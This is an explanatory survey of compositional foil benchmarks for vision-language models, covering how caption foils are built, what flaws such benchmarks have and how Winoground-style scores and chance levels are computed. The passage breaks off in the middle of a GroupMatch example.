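# Testing vision-language models with compositional foils: attributes, relations, counting and logical connectives

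## What is a compositional foil test?

A compositional foil test checks whether a vision-language model, an AI system that takes in both images and text, connects the details of a sentence to a picture or only the gist. The tester gives the model one image and two captions. One caption is true, and the other, called the foil, is the same caption with one small change that makes it false. If the model picks the true caption, researchers take this as evidence that it connected the changed words to the image.

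Suppose a photograph has the caption "two black dogs chasing a white cat in a garden with a tree and a bench". Here are four foils for it, shortened to the part that matters:

- "two white dogs chasing a black cat". Every word of the caption is still there. To reject this foil, a model must know which colour belongs to which animal. Knowing that the picture contains dogs, a cat, something black and something white is no help.
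- "a white cat chasing two black dogs". The words are again the same. The model must know who is chasing whom, and that English marks this by word order.
- "three black dogs chasing a white cat". The model must count the dogs, leaving out any other animal.
- "a garden with a tree but no bench". The model must notice that "no" denies the bench. A model that merely looks for the things a caption mentions will find a bench and be satisfied.

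Attributes, relations, counting and logical connectives all depend on compositionality, which means that a sentence's meaning depends on its parts and on how the sentence combines them. The word has a slightly wider use for models that handle images. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) defines it as the ability to identify which properties, relations, quantities and states go with which things, in both the image and the caption, and to match the two. Grounding means connecting words and sentence structure to what is in the image, as opposed to judging the sentence alone.

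A valid foil is false of the image, differs minimally from the caption and reads as naturally as the caption. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark made of such foils, also requires independent judges to agree that the caption fits the image and the foil does not. Naturalness is easy to overlook, and foils that lack it have caused much of the trouble in this field. Researchers call foils hard negatives when they use them to train a model instead of testing it.

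### How a model judges a caption

Dual encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, turn the image into one list of numbers (a vector) and the caption into another of the same length. The score is the cosine similarity of the two, which is high when the vectors point the same way:

s(caption, image) = (t · v) / (|t| |v|)

where t is the caption's vector and v the image's. The model passes an item if s(caption, image) is greater than s(foil, image). The two encoders work separately, so whatever distinguishes black dogs and a white cat from white dogs and a black cat has to survive in a single vector on each side. The design persists because it makes search cheap: a search engine can compute the vectors of a million images once and store them. It also has a cost. Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders on pairs of artificial but natural-looking images that differ by one edit, such as the colour of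 a tin, and all 22 scored at or below chance. Their task is harder than the basic foil test, since the model must also match each caption to the right one of two nearly identical pictures.

Joint encoders, such as LXMERT and ViLBERT (both from 2019), process the image and the sentence together, so that a word can affect how the model represents a region of the picture and vice versa. A small classifier, called a matching head, then outputs the probability that the image and sentence belong together. Developers train this head on both matched and mismatched pairs. Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) point out in *HNC* that the mismatched captions usually come from other images in the same training batch, so they describe something else altogether. The training data therefore includes many contrasts as obvious as a kitchen and a ski slope, but very few as fine as two jars and three.

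Generative models, such as GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-VL, read an image and write text. They have no built-in matching score, so the tester has to derive one. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the caption inside a question, "Does this figure show '...'? Please answer yes or no", and measure the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes". The tester does this once with the caption and once with the foil, then compares the two probabilities. The method needs access to these probabilities because a model may answer "yes" to both the caption and the foil while giving "Yes" a much higher probability for one of them. *DEPICT* (2026), a method for scoring generated images, still uses the same question for one part of its score. Delisle and Perona name two alternatives. One is to show the model both captions and let it pick.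 The other is to compute the probability that the model would write the caption for the image, which also depends on how common the sentence is with or without the image.

### Why image search does not test composition

Before foil tests, researchers mostly measured vision-language models by retrieval. The model ranks all the captions in a test set by how well they match an image, and the usual score is the share of images for which a correct caption ranks first. The captions are long and the pool is large, but nearly all the wrong captions belong to other photographs, which contain other objects. A model that recognises a horse and some grass can discard almost all of them without working out that the horse is eating the grass.

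In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how much models depend on word order. They took the 5,000 test images of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and shuffled the words of every caption, so that "the grass is eating the horse" might become "eating the grass is horse the". BLIP, a model from 2022, ranked a correct caption first for 81.4% of the images with the original captions and 69.0% with the scrambled ones. CLIP fell from 50.3% to 34.1%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call such losses marginal, though CLIP lost about a third of its score. Both models still scored far above chance, which is about one in 5,000, even though the scrambled captions had no usable sentence structure. When given a photograph of a horse eating grass and two sentences to choose from, the same BLIP model assigned 81% probability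 to "the grass is eating the horse".

The point applies to training as well as testing. CLIP learns by a kind of retrieval. It computes the similarity of every image in a batch to every caption, and training raises the similarity of the true pairs above that of the rest. If batches rarely contain two captions with the same words in different arrangements, training does little to make the model learn the arrangement.

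Retrieval also has an opposite fault, which Hodosh and Hockenmaier (2016) had already noted in *Focused Evaluation for Image Description with Binary Forced-Choice Tasks*. Among thousands of captions written for other images, some will also fit the test image, and the model is marked wrong for choosing them.

### FOIL it! and what its captions gave away

Hodosh and Hockenmaier's remedy was close to the modern foil test, pairing each image with one correct caption and one focused distractor. In one of their tasks, the distractor swapped two people in the sentence, so that a man holding a boy became a boy holding a man. On the 296 pairs of this task, a system that generated captions from images scored 69.3%. A simple language model scored 69.8% without access to the images, using only which words tend to follow which. Men carry children more often than the reverse, and a model can learn this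 from text alone.

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) named the method and applied it at large scale in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*. They made each foil by replacing one noun in a COCO caption with another from the same broad category, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle" or "bird" with "dog". To make sure the object mattered to the picture, they replaced a noun only if it appeared in more than one of the image's captions. The replacement had to name an object that COCO's annotators had not marked in the image. For each image, they kept the foil that an automatic captioning system rated most probable, hoping to remove giveaways. This produced nearly 300,000 pairs of caption and foil.

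Models at the time did badly at judging whether single captions were correct, where chance is 50%. The best model that used both image and text reached 64.1%, while a majority vote of three human judges reached 92.9%. A blind model, which gets only the text, reached 55.6%, and Shekhar and colleagues concluded that the language of their captions gave very little indication of which were wrong.

A year later, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) overturned that conclusion in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*. They trained a classifier only on the words in each caption, without their order or the image, and it labelled 89.3% of the captions correctly. Adding the output of a standard image-recognition network did not help (88.4%), but adding an exact count of the objects in the picture raised accuracy to 96.5%. The images therefore held useful information, but a model could label most captions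 correctly without it. In 96.6% of cases, the word that most influenced the text-only classifier's decision was the foil word itself. The classifier had apparently learned which nouns, alongside which other words, tend to be replacements.

The two blind scores, 55.6% and 89.3%, are far apart. Madhyastha and colleagues also trained a blind model of the same general type as the earlier one (an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word), and it scored 85.1%. They attribute the high scores to bias in the data but do not explain why the earlier model did not exploit it. A low blind score therefore shows only that one particular blind model found no giveaway, and another may find one.

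Text-only models can also often identify the correct FOIL it! caption without training on the dataset. Parcalabescu and colleagues gave FOIL it! items to GPT-1 and GPT-2, language models from 2018 and 2019, and counted the sentence each model predicted better as its choice. GPT-1 was right 77.5% of the time and GPT-2 80.7%. Neither model had learned patterns in how the foils were written. They succeeded because replacing the noun often made the sentence odder. CLIP, which was also given the image, scored 88.8% on the same items, and this score should be compared with GPT-2's 80.7% as well as with the 50% expected from guessing.

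Noun foils are also barely compositional, since a model can reject "motorcycle" just by recognising a bicycle. Shekhar and some of the same colleagues soon made sets of foils with changed verbs, adjectives, adverbs and prepositions, and later tests moved much further beyond nouns.

Language researchers arrived at a similar design for similar reasons. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that test makers alter existing items slightly, by hand, so that the right answer changes. They call the altered versions of one item a contrast set. One of their ten examples is visual: a sentence about two similarly coloured dogs face to face becomes false when the dogs turn into cats, when two becomes three, or when "similarly-colored" becomes "differently-colored". Accuracy was up to 25% lower on contrast sets than on the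 original tests. A small edit keeps any accidental clues from the original item, so those clues now point to the wrong answer. This works only if the edit adds no new clue, and FOIL it! shows how easily an automatic replacement can add one.

### From a score to a claim about grounding

Every foil test rests on the same short argument:

1. The foil is false of the image, and the caption is true.
2. Nothing but the image tells the caption and the foil apart.
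3. The model prefers the caption.
4. So the model used the image to interpret the changed words.

Each premise can fail. Some foils turn out to be true. In FOIL it!, all the human judges accepted a foil about a cat next to an "opened keyboard", where the original caption mentioned a laptop. They also accepted "blue and banana large birds", where "banana" had replaced "orange" and passed as a colour. A foil that swaps roles can also be true, because if a man is talking with a woman, a woman is talking with a man. Hodosh and Hockenmaier had to remove such pairs. Captions meant to be true can also be false, as when someone wrote "motorcycle" for a bicycle. Parcalabescu and colleagues showed each candidate item to three judges and kept those for which at least two chose the caption and rejected the foil, which removed about one item in eight.

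The text alone can reveal which sentence is the foil, as it did in FOIL it!, so test makers now take precautions. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) describes using text-only models to remove foils that can be identified without the image. In *Auto-Comp* (2026), a program swaps words within a fixed sentence pattern, so the caption and foil have the same length and differ only in the swapped elements. A text-only model then checks the results. Swapping leaves both sentences with the same words, so no single word identifies the foil, but one sentence can still be more likely than the other. Of the four foils at the start of this section, a text-only model would probably catch only the cat chasing two dogs.

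What counts as a preference depends on how the tester asks the question. The best model in the FOIL it! study accepted 91.9% of the true captions but detected only 36.4% of the foils. Its overall accuracy of 64.1% doesn't show that it accepted most captions, true or false. If the model instead has to choose between a caption and its foil, random guessing picks the true caption half the time.

The conclusion may not follow even when all the premises hold. A model may use the image differently from how the foil maker intended. For example, it can reject a noun foil by recognising one object and ignoring the rest of the sentence. Gardner and colleagues state that contrast sets have "only negative predictive power", and the same limit applies to foils. Failure on valid foils shows that a model lacks the tested ability, at least for those items, but success does not show how it would do on other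 foils.

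## Which families of foil tests exist, and which parts of language do they target?

Foil tests can usefully be sorted by operation and by phenomenon. The operation is how the tester turns a true caption into a foil: by replacing, swapping, adding, negating or shuffling words, or by changing the image instead. The phenomenon is the part of language that the change affects: objects, attributes, relations, action roles (who does what to whom), number, existence or coreference (what a pronoun refers to).

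### What each operation can reveal

A replacement foil substitutes one word for another, as when "a metal box" becomes "a wood box". A model that fails this test probably does not recognise the material, but one that passes may have recognised metal somewhere in the picture without connecting it to the box. Dönmez and colleagues made replacements harder by taking the new word from the same picture. One of their foils puts some jars to the left of the table instead of the door, and because the picture shows both, recognising a table is not enough to tell the caption from the foil. Detecting the replacement of "on" with "underneath" also takes more than recognising one object, since a preposition describes how two things are placed.

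In a swap, two parts of the caption change places, as when "a girl in white facing a man in black" becomes "a girl in black facing a man in white". The words are the same, so the model must keep track of which attribute or role belongs to which object, which is called binding. Delisle and Perona compared swaps with single changes in the same scenes, changing one object's colour in some items and exchanging two objects' colours in others. Each item has two images and two captions, and a model passes only if it gets every comparison right, which would happen 16.7% of the time with random scores. Their 22 dual encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the single colour changes, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% of the colour swaps. Delisle and Perona conclude that the encoders prefer the wrong pairing, which may be too strong, because a model that scores the same caption higher for both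 images also fails every item. On either reading, the encoders detect colours much better than they match them to objects.

Swaps are harder to write than replacements. They require two comparable things in one picture, and they often produce absurd captions, such as one describing a fence that stands behind a woman and looks at an elephant.

An addition foil inserts an extra detail into the caption, such as changing an elephant under a tree to "an elephant and a squirrel" under a tree. This tests whether one unsupported detail lowers a model's score when the rest of the sentence is right. The model only has to detect that the squirrel is missing from the image, not relate it to anything else. The foil is also always longer than the caption, so a model that gives shorter sentences higher scores regardless of the image would pass.

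Negation foils insert "no" or "not", as in "A teddy bear next to a stuffed fish. There is no teddy bear." They can show whether the negative word affects the score. But if only the foils contain negative words, a model can identify the foils without using the image, so some test makers leave negation out.

Shuffling tests scramble the word order of a caption. A model that scores the scrambled caption as highly as the original ignores word order. Passing is only weak evidence that a model understands the caption, since a grammar checker can also tell the two captions apart without seeing the image.

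All these operations leave the picture unchanged, so they cannot test whether the model would recognise the scene that the foil describes. That test needs a second image, such as the same garden cart with a blue tin instead of a red one, and it is hard to keep everything else the same. For Winoground, a hand-made set of 400 items from 2022, experts searched a photo library for separate pictures to fit each of two captions. Delisle and Perona found that about 97% of the pixels differ between the two images in sets like this, so a model may tell them apart by the setting. In their own set, CompoSET, an image generator redraws one detail, which changes 8% of the pixels on average. Changes of action, pose or role alter 21% to 31% of the pixels, because the generator has to redraw whole bodies.

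Most caption foils come from three of these operations: swaps, replacements and additions. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (2025) reports that these three covered a large share of the foils in VALSE and in ARO, a benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, when a language model sorted them.

### VALSE: one test for each linguistic phenomenon

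Parcalabescu and colleagues organised VALSE by phenomenon and chose an operation to suit each one. The benchmark has six parts, which they call pieces.

| Piece | Items | How the foil is made | Example (caption / foil) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 505 | Remove or insert "no" | There are no animals / animals shown |
| Plurality | 851 | Change singular to plural or the reverse | some flowers / exactly one flower |
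| Counting | 2,459 | Replace the number | There are four / six zebras |
| Relations | 535 | Replace the preposition | a pocket knife on / underneath a table |
| Actions | 1,633 | Replace the verb, or swap the participants | A man shouts at a woman / A woman shouts at a man |
| Coreference | 812 | Change "yes" to "no" or the reverse | Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo? No / Yes |

The items reuse existing data. For existence and counting, a program turned questions with numerical answers into statements, so "How many animals are shown? 0" became "There are no animals shown". Half of the true existence captions say that something is absent, so the word "no" does not reveal which caption is the foil. One of the counting piece's three parts pairs true captions about four or more things with foils about zero to three, so a model that favours common, small numbers will fail it. The figure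 for actions comes from the paper's overview and is slightly higher than the total for the two action tests, which have 648 and 949 items.

VALSE has no piece for attributes such as colour or material, which most other benchmarks include. It is unusual in testing coreference. Each coreference item consists of a caption, a question containing a pronoun and a one-word answer, all taken from a collection of dialogues about pictures. CLIP scored 52.1% at choosing between the true and the false answer, where guessing gives 50%. The best model of the time, a version of the joint encoder ViLBERT trained on several tasks at once, scored 75.7%. On a separate set of 104 items, CLIP scored 49.7% and the ViLBERT model 69.2%. The text-only models GPT-1 and GPT-2 stayed close to 50% on the main set, which suggests that the wording alone gave little indication of the true answer.

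It is less clear whether these items test pronouns. To answer "Is she wearing a helmet?" about a picture of one woman on a motorcycle, a model only has to find a helmet. In other items, such as "Is this outside?", the pronoun refers to the whole picture. CLIP's failure is also hard to interpret, because a caption followed by a question and an answer looks very different from the captions CLIP was trained on.

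The scores are from 2022, but VALSE is still in use. *FewMMBench* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) draws on all six VALSE pieces to test 26 generative models, and *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) uses machine translations of VALSE.

### Foils from scene graphs

A scene graph records the objects in a picture, their attributes and the relations between them. Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs, comes with scene graphs. A program can look up that a black bear is holding a stick, then replace "black", "holding" or "stick" to make a foil. It can produce thousands of foils this way.

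*VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) builds its foils from Visual Genome and three other annotated collections. It divides attributes into colour, material, size, state and action, and relations into spatial relations and actions. Every foil replaces part of the true caption, which makes scores for different phenomena easier to compare. CLIP scored the true caption above the foil 82.8% of the time for objects, 67.9% for attributes and 64.2% for relations. Six of the seven models tested did best on objects and worst on relations.

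VL-CheckList also divides its object items by the object's size and position in the picture. CLIP's accuracy was about 13% lower for small objects than for large ones, and about 12% lower at the edge of the picture than at the centre. An object score therefore depends partly on how easy the object is to see. The benchmark's larger weakness is that its program chose many replacements at random, which produced captions like "Sheep is hardwood".

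Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, used scene graphs to study two further questions: can models handle new combinations of familiar words, and can they handle longer captions? For new combinations, they call each object, attribute or relation an atom, and each pairing such as "black dog" a compound. They searched the captions of three public training sets for both, then divided their test captions into three groups:

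- The model has seen every compound in training.
- The model has seen every atom, but at least one compound is new.
- At least one atom is new.

A model that has learned "black" and "dog" as separate ideas should do about as well on captions with new compounds as on captions whose compounds appeared in training. With replacement foils, models trained on LAION-400M, the largest set, ranked the true caption first more than 10 percentage points less often when a compound was new, and 12.5 points less often in one case. Models trained on the two smaller sets lost only 3 to 5 points, but Ma and colleagues caution that these models did badly on both groups of captions, which leaves less room for a drop. The method requires access to the training captions, so it cannot test models whose developers keep their data secret.

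To test the effect of caption length, Ma and colleagues built captions from 4 to 12 atoms, which they collected by moving at random between connected items in a scene graph. They used templates to write the shortest captions and the language model GPT-3 to write the rest. Models scored well above chance on captions with four atoms, but as captions grew, accuracy fell to near chance on replacement foils and below chance on swap foils. The swap result is less reliable because human checkers confirmed only about 70% of the swap foils as false.

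The decline with length seen in the models of 2022 persisted in 2026, when *Where Does Composition Break?* reported it for every type of model tested. Generative models scored highest but also declined most steeply. The same paper introduces SCoDA, a set of foils that make the same replacement in a full caption and in a short sentence about one detail, such as "There is a sofa in the image." Accuracy fell mainly when the caption contained more parts of the same kind as the changed word, for example more attributes when the foil changed an attribute. Extra words may also lower accuracy somewhat by themselves. Delisle and Perona embedded the same changed phrase in captions of about 4, 7 and 25 words, and most dual encoders lost two or three points between the shortest and the longest.

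Dönmez and colleagues produced the most varied set from scene graphs. HNC has twelve types of caption in five groups, shown here with the caption and foil separated by a slash:

- Attributes (two types): "The black and white / gray cat is on the table."
- Relations (two types): "The bowl is to the left of / to the right of the cat."
- Counting (two types): "There are two / three jars", or "There are more / fewer apples than jars."
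- Existence (two types): "There is at least one / no cat to the right of the bowl."
- Reasoning (four types): captions with "both ... and" or "either ... or", in which one attribute or one relation is wrong.

A program generated more than 16 million of these captions for training. For testing, 19 students wrote 3,201 captions for 100 images. ViLBERT classified 48.3% of the test captions correctly before training on HNC and 66.4% afterwards, where chance is 50%. After training, it reached 78.2% on simple attributes but only 57.0% on captions that join two relations with "both ... and". Much of the gain came from the amount of data. ViLBERT reached 54.1% when Dönmez and colleagues trained it on a sample of HNC as large as FOIL it!, compared with 51.6% when they trained it on FOIL it!.

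### Foils written by language models

Programs that fill in templates or exchange words often write clumsy sentences. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, had ChatGPT write the foils instead. For a replacement, ChatGPT first listed the nouns, adjectives or relations in a COCO caption, then proposed a substitute for one of them, and finally wrote the new sentence. For a swap, it first had to say whether the caption contained two parts that could sensibly change places. People then removed foils that were true of the picture, which can happen when "child" becomes "girl". The result was 7,512 items of seven types:

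| | Object | Attribute | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 1,652 | 788 | 1,406 |
| Swap | 246 | 666 | none |
| Add | 2,062 | 692 | none |

The empty cells are deliberate, because swapping or adding relations tends to produce nonsense. The other cells vary widely in size. Only 912 items (12%) are swaps, so an average over all items mostly reflects foils that do not require binding. One of OpenAI's larger CLIP models chose the true caption for 94.1% of the object replacements but only 60.2% of the object swaps.

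### Tests built around generated images

The newest benchmarks generate or edit the pictures too, so the tester can decide what a scene contains. *Auto-Comp* describes scenes with two or three objects and tests colour and position. Besides swaps, it has "confusion" foils, which may repeat an object or a colour. N objects in N colours allow N! − 1 swap foils and N^(2N) − 1 confusion foils. With two objects, there is 1 swap foil and there are 15 confusion foils; with three, there are 5 and 728.

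If a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, the foil "a red cube and a red sphere" is false, but it mentions only a colour and shapes that are in the picture. A model that only checks whether each word matches something in the picture will accept it. *Auto-Comp* reports that dual encoders were highly susceptible to foils with this kind of repetition.

Image generators have trouble with binding as well. Only 3.1% of the pictures meant to show three coloured objects on a white background passed *Auto-Comp*'s automatic checks. A vision-language model checked the colours and agreed with human experts more than 94% of the time. This filtering may make the test a little easier, since it leaves out pictures that the checking model could not read.

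CompoSET has 1,776 items covering 16 types of change, with about 22 foils for each of its 80 scenes. Having many foils per scene helps to separate a difficult scene from a difficult change, which a benchmark with one foil per picture cannot do. Seventeen scenes were hard for most of the 22 dual encoders across all of the scene's foils. One person reviewed every attempted foil and rejected 22.4% of them, including 41% of those that added or removed an object.

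*VisMin* (2024) and *MinCU* (2026) also use pairs of images with one small difference in an object, attribute, number or relation. *MinCU* has 2,000 pairs, each made of a real photograph and an edited copy.

### The main tests compared

In this table, "rules" means that a program changed the words by a fixed procedure.

| Benchmark | Year | Operations | Phenomena | Images | Foils | Known weakness |
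|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOIL it! | 2017 | Replace | Objects | COCO photographs | Rules | Text alone gives most foils away |
| VALSE | 2022 | Replace, swap, negate | Existence, number, relations, actions, coreference | Mostly COCO photographs | Rules and language models | Some relation and action foils are implausible |
| Winoground | 2022 | Swap, change image | Objects, relations | Photo library | People | Only 400 items; the paired images differ in many ways |
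| VL-CheckList | 2022 | Replace | Objects, attributes, relations | Four annotated collections | Rules | Many nonsensical foils |
| ARO | 2022 | Swap, shuffle | Attributes, relations, word order | Visual Genome, COCO, Flickr30k | Rules | Many absurd or ungrammatical foils |
| CREPE | 2022 | Replace, swap, negate | Objects, attributes, relations | Visual Genome | Rules and language models | About 30% of swap and negation foils not confirmed as false |
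| HNC | 2023 | Replace, negate | Attributes, relations, number, existence, "and", "or" | Photographs with scene graphs | Rules for training, people for testing | Test set covers only 100 images |
| SugarCrepe | 2023 | Replace, swap, add | Objects, attributes, relations | COCO photographs | ChatGPT | Only 12% of items are swaps |
| Auto-Comp | 2026 | Swap, repeat | Colour, position | Generated | Rules | A vision-language model selects the images |
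| SCoDA | 2026 | Replace | Objects, attributes, relations | Visual Genome | Language models | No swaps; may inherit annotation errors |
| MinCU | 2026 | Change image | Objects, attributes, number, relations | Edited photographs | Image-editing model | Favours photographs with clear objects |
| CompoSET | 2026 | Replace, swap, change image | Objects, attributes, number, relations, actions, roles | Generated | Generative models | One reviewer; only 45 role swaps |

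## How are the answers scored, and what counts as chance?

The most lenient common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of items on which the true caption scores higher than its foil. Chance is 50%. The measure needs only a score for each caption, so it works for dual encoders such as CLIP, which don't classify a single caption as true or false.

To measure accuracy at a threshold, the tester fixes a cut-off, such as a matching probability of one half, and treats sentences above it as accepted and those below it as rejected. Accuracy is the share of captions and foils combined that the model gets right. Guessing gives 50%, but so does accepting every sentence. Parcalabescu and colleagues therefore also measure how well a model does on captions alone and on foils alone, and report the lower of the two scores. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0 on this measure.

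These measures can diverge widely. The version of ViLBERT trained on several tasks at once had these results on VALSE's 535 preposition foils:

| Measure | Result (%) |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 67.7 |
| Accuracy at a threshold | 53.4 |
| True captions accepted | 93.5 |
| Foils rejected (the lower figure) | 13.3 |

The model accepted nearly everything, so its verdicts were almost useless. Yet changing the preposition lowered its score on about two thirds of the items, which suggests that the changed word had some effect. The 13.3 is more useful for filtering bad captions out of a dataset, while pairwise accuracy is better for detecting weak sensitivity to a word. VisualBERT, another joint encoder, erred in the opposite direction, rejecting 97.3% of the same foils but accepting only 1.3% of the true captions.

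Parcalabescu and colleagues call the figures for captions and foils "precisions". The term can mislead because precision normally means the share of accepted sentences that are true, which here would be about 52%. The published figures, 93.5% for captions and 13.3% for foils, appear to be the shares of captions accepted and foils rejected, since they average to the overall accuracy of 53.4%.

They also report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen caption scores higher than a randomly chosen foil, usually one for a different image. Chance is again 50%, and ViLBERT got 55.8%. This is much lower than its pairwise accuracy because some pictures and sentences get high scores whatever they are paired with, so a foil for a picture that tends to score high can outscore the true caption of one that tends to score low.

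### Winoground

Adding a second image allows a stricter test. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual way of scoring such tests. Each of its 400 expert-written items has two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The captions swap objects in 141 items, relations (verbs, adjectives, prepositions or adverbs) in 233, and both in 26, as in "it's a fire truck" and "it's a truck fire".

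The model scores all four combinations of image and caption. In the table below, s12 is the score of image 1 with caption 2, so s11 and s22 are the scores of the true pairs.

| Score | The model passes an item if | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Text score | s11 > s12 and s22 > s21 (right caption for each image) | 1/4 |
| Image score | s11 > s21 and s22 > s12 (right image for each caption) | 1/4 |
| Group score | all four comparisons are right | 1/6 |

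The text score is pairwise accuracy, but the model must pick the right caption for both images of an item. A blind model, which ignores the images, can never pass. It gives a caption the same score whichever image is shown, so it picks the same caption for both. The same model might do very well if each item had only one image.

To pass the group score, a model must score both true pairs higher than both false pairs. If the four scores are random, any two of the four pairs are equally likely to score highest. Only one of these six combinations is right, so chance is 1/6. Chance falls quickly with larger groups and is 1/60 for three images and three captions.

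Thrush and colleagues tested 17 versions of the models available in 2022. These are some of the results:

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |

No model reached chance on the image score or the group score. With 400 items, a random scorer would get a group score between about 13% and 20% in 95% of attempts, so VinVL's 14.5% is compatible with guessing. The other 16 results, all 11% or lower, are reliably worse than guessing.

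As with the colour swaps in CompoSET, a model can get such scores without preferring false pairings. If it scores one photograph higher with both captions, it also fails the item every time. Thrush and colleagues saw this pattern most clearly on items whose two images came from the same photo series, where most models had a group score of 0.

The human result is probably too low. Thrush and colleagues showed crowd workers one image and one caption at a time, asked whether they matched, and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. At least ten people judged each combination. Some items depend on slight preferences that this method misses. For example, all ten workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both of its images, although it fits one better. Thrush and colleagues expected much higher human scores if people could see both images and both captions together.

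### Which Winoground items test composition?

Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, examined every item and found that many need more than composition, or something else altogether. They marked these problems:

- **No real composition.** The words change meaning instead of changing places in the scene, as in items built on "banana split" or "fishing for compliments".
- **Ambiguity.** At least one caption fits both images or neither, and the right pairing emerges only when all four are compared.
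- **Visual difficulty.** In 38 items, something essential is small, blurred or hidden in the background.
- **Unusual material.** This covers 56 items with odd images and 50 with odd captions, such as "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat.
- **Complex reasoning.** One item requires the reader to know that "chaud" is French for hot.

That left 171 items with no such problem. CLIP's image and group scores were 0 on the 38 visually difficult items, possibly more because it had trouble recognizing what was in the images than because it misunderstood the sentences. But the models also did badly on the 171 ordinary items, and CLIP beat chance on all three scores only where no real composition was needed. So the flaws in the dataset explain some of the failure, but not most of it.

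Diwan and colleagues also found large differences between models with similarly poor scores. They had each model rank all 800 Winoground images for each caption. CLIP placed the right image in its top two for 54.4% of captions and LXMERT for only 10.1%. A model can reach the top two without telling the paired images apart, so LXMERT often failed at the easier task of finding the right scene.

Another experiment tested whether the captions' shared vocabulary caused the low scores. They paraphrased the captions so that the two no longer had the same words, then combined the scores of each caption and its paraphrases. CLIP's group score rose only from 9.50 to 9.75 and UNITER's from 7.25 to 8.25. Yet in 84.7% of the cases tested in UNITER, a simple classifier using the model's internal representations could completely separate the paraphrases of one caption from those of the other. Diwan and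 colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is connecting the sentence to the image, since the model's representations already distinguish the sentences. The evidence is weaker for CLIP, where the simple classifier succeeded in only 3.5% of cases and a more flexible one beat chance by about 10 percentage points.

### Scoring models that write text

Testers get scores from generative models in three main ways:

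- **Probability of "Yes".** Lin and colleagues' method, known as VQAScore, gives a graded score for every combination of image and caption, so all the measures above apply. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) uses a variant that divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".
- **Yes or no in words.** The tester uses only the written answer, which works with any model but can produce ties.
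- **Multiple choice.** The model sees both captions at once and can compare them directly, which the other methods do not allow. The tester has to vary the order, because a model that always picks the first option would otherwise look very good or very bad.

The chance level for the group score depends on whether it is computed from separate answers or from graded scores. With yes-or-no answers, a model passes only if it says "yes" to both true pairs and "no" to both false ones. Tossing a coin for each answer succeeds 1/16 of the time. The same holds for four separate multiple-choice questions, two about captions and two about images. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning* gives 1/16 as the chance level for its group scores, but it computes them from graded scores, for which the right figure is 1/6. A result of 10% would therefore be above the paper's stated chance level but below the correct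 one.

Benchmarks also differ in how they score ties. Winoground counts them as failures. The formula that Parcalabescu and colleagues give for pairwise accuracy counts them as successes, so a model that gave every sentence the same score would get 100%. The difference hardly matters for CLIP, whose scores have many decimal places and so rarely tie, but it would matter for yes-or-no answers.

*SAGE* (2026) shows how much the scoring method can change a result. It asks models to find, among ten images, the one that fits an ambiguous word in context. This is not a foil test, but it uses the same ways of getting a score from a generative model. The models either rated each image from 0 to 100 or answered a yes-or-no question, with the answer probabilities used as the score. On one of the three datasets, Gemma3-12B put the right image first 58.8% of the time with ratings and 75.6% with probabilities,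 while GPT-4.1-mini moved only from 78.6% to 80.8%. The gap between the models shrank from about 20 points to 5. Whole-number ratings produce more ties, which may be part of the reason.

Large generative models have done far better on Winoground than the models of 2022. In *Test-Time Matching*, Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2026) report that the previous best group score was 58.75, which other researchers obtained with elaborate prompting of GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model. Using VQAScore, they measured 69.75 for the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. Part of the difference may come from the scoring method. They chose GPT-4.1 because GPT-5's answer probabilities were not available when they ran their tests in 2025. Results for newer models may therefore have to come from written answers, which would make them hard to compare with these scores. *COCO-Tree* (2025), which also uses VQAScore as a baseline,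 raised the Winoground results of several open generative models by about 5% on average by adding a structured reasoning step.

Dual encoders have scored near or below chance. Zhu and colleagues measured a group score of 13.00 for a larger SigLIP model. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports 7.8 for a large CLIP model and 17.5 for BLIPv2, which also scores how well images and captions match. Generating text does not guarantee a higher score, since SmolVLM-256M, a very small generative model, scored 7.25.

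### GroupMatch

The group score is still the main measure in recent work such as *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026). Zhu and colleagues argue that it greatly understates what models can do. Their alternative, GroupMatch, asks only whether the true pairing has a higher total than the false one:

s11 + s22 > s12 + s21

Suppose a model gives these scores:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
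|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | s11 = 0.30 | s12 = 0.28 |
| Image 2 | s21 = 0.33 | s22 = 0.32 |

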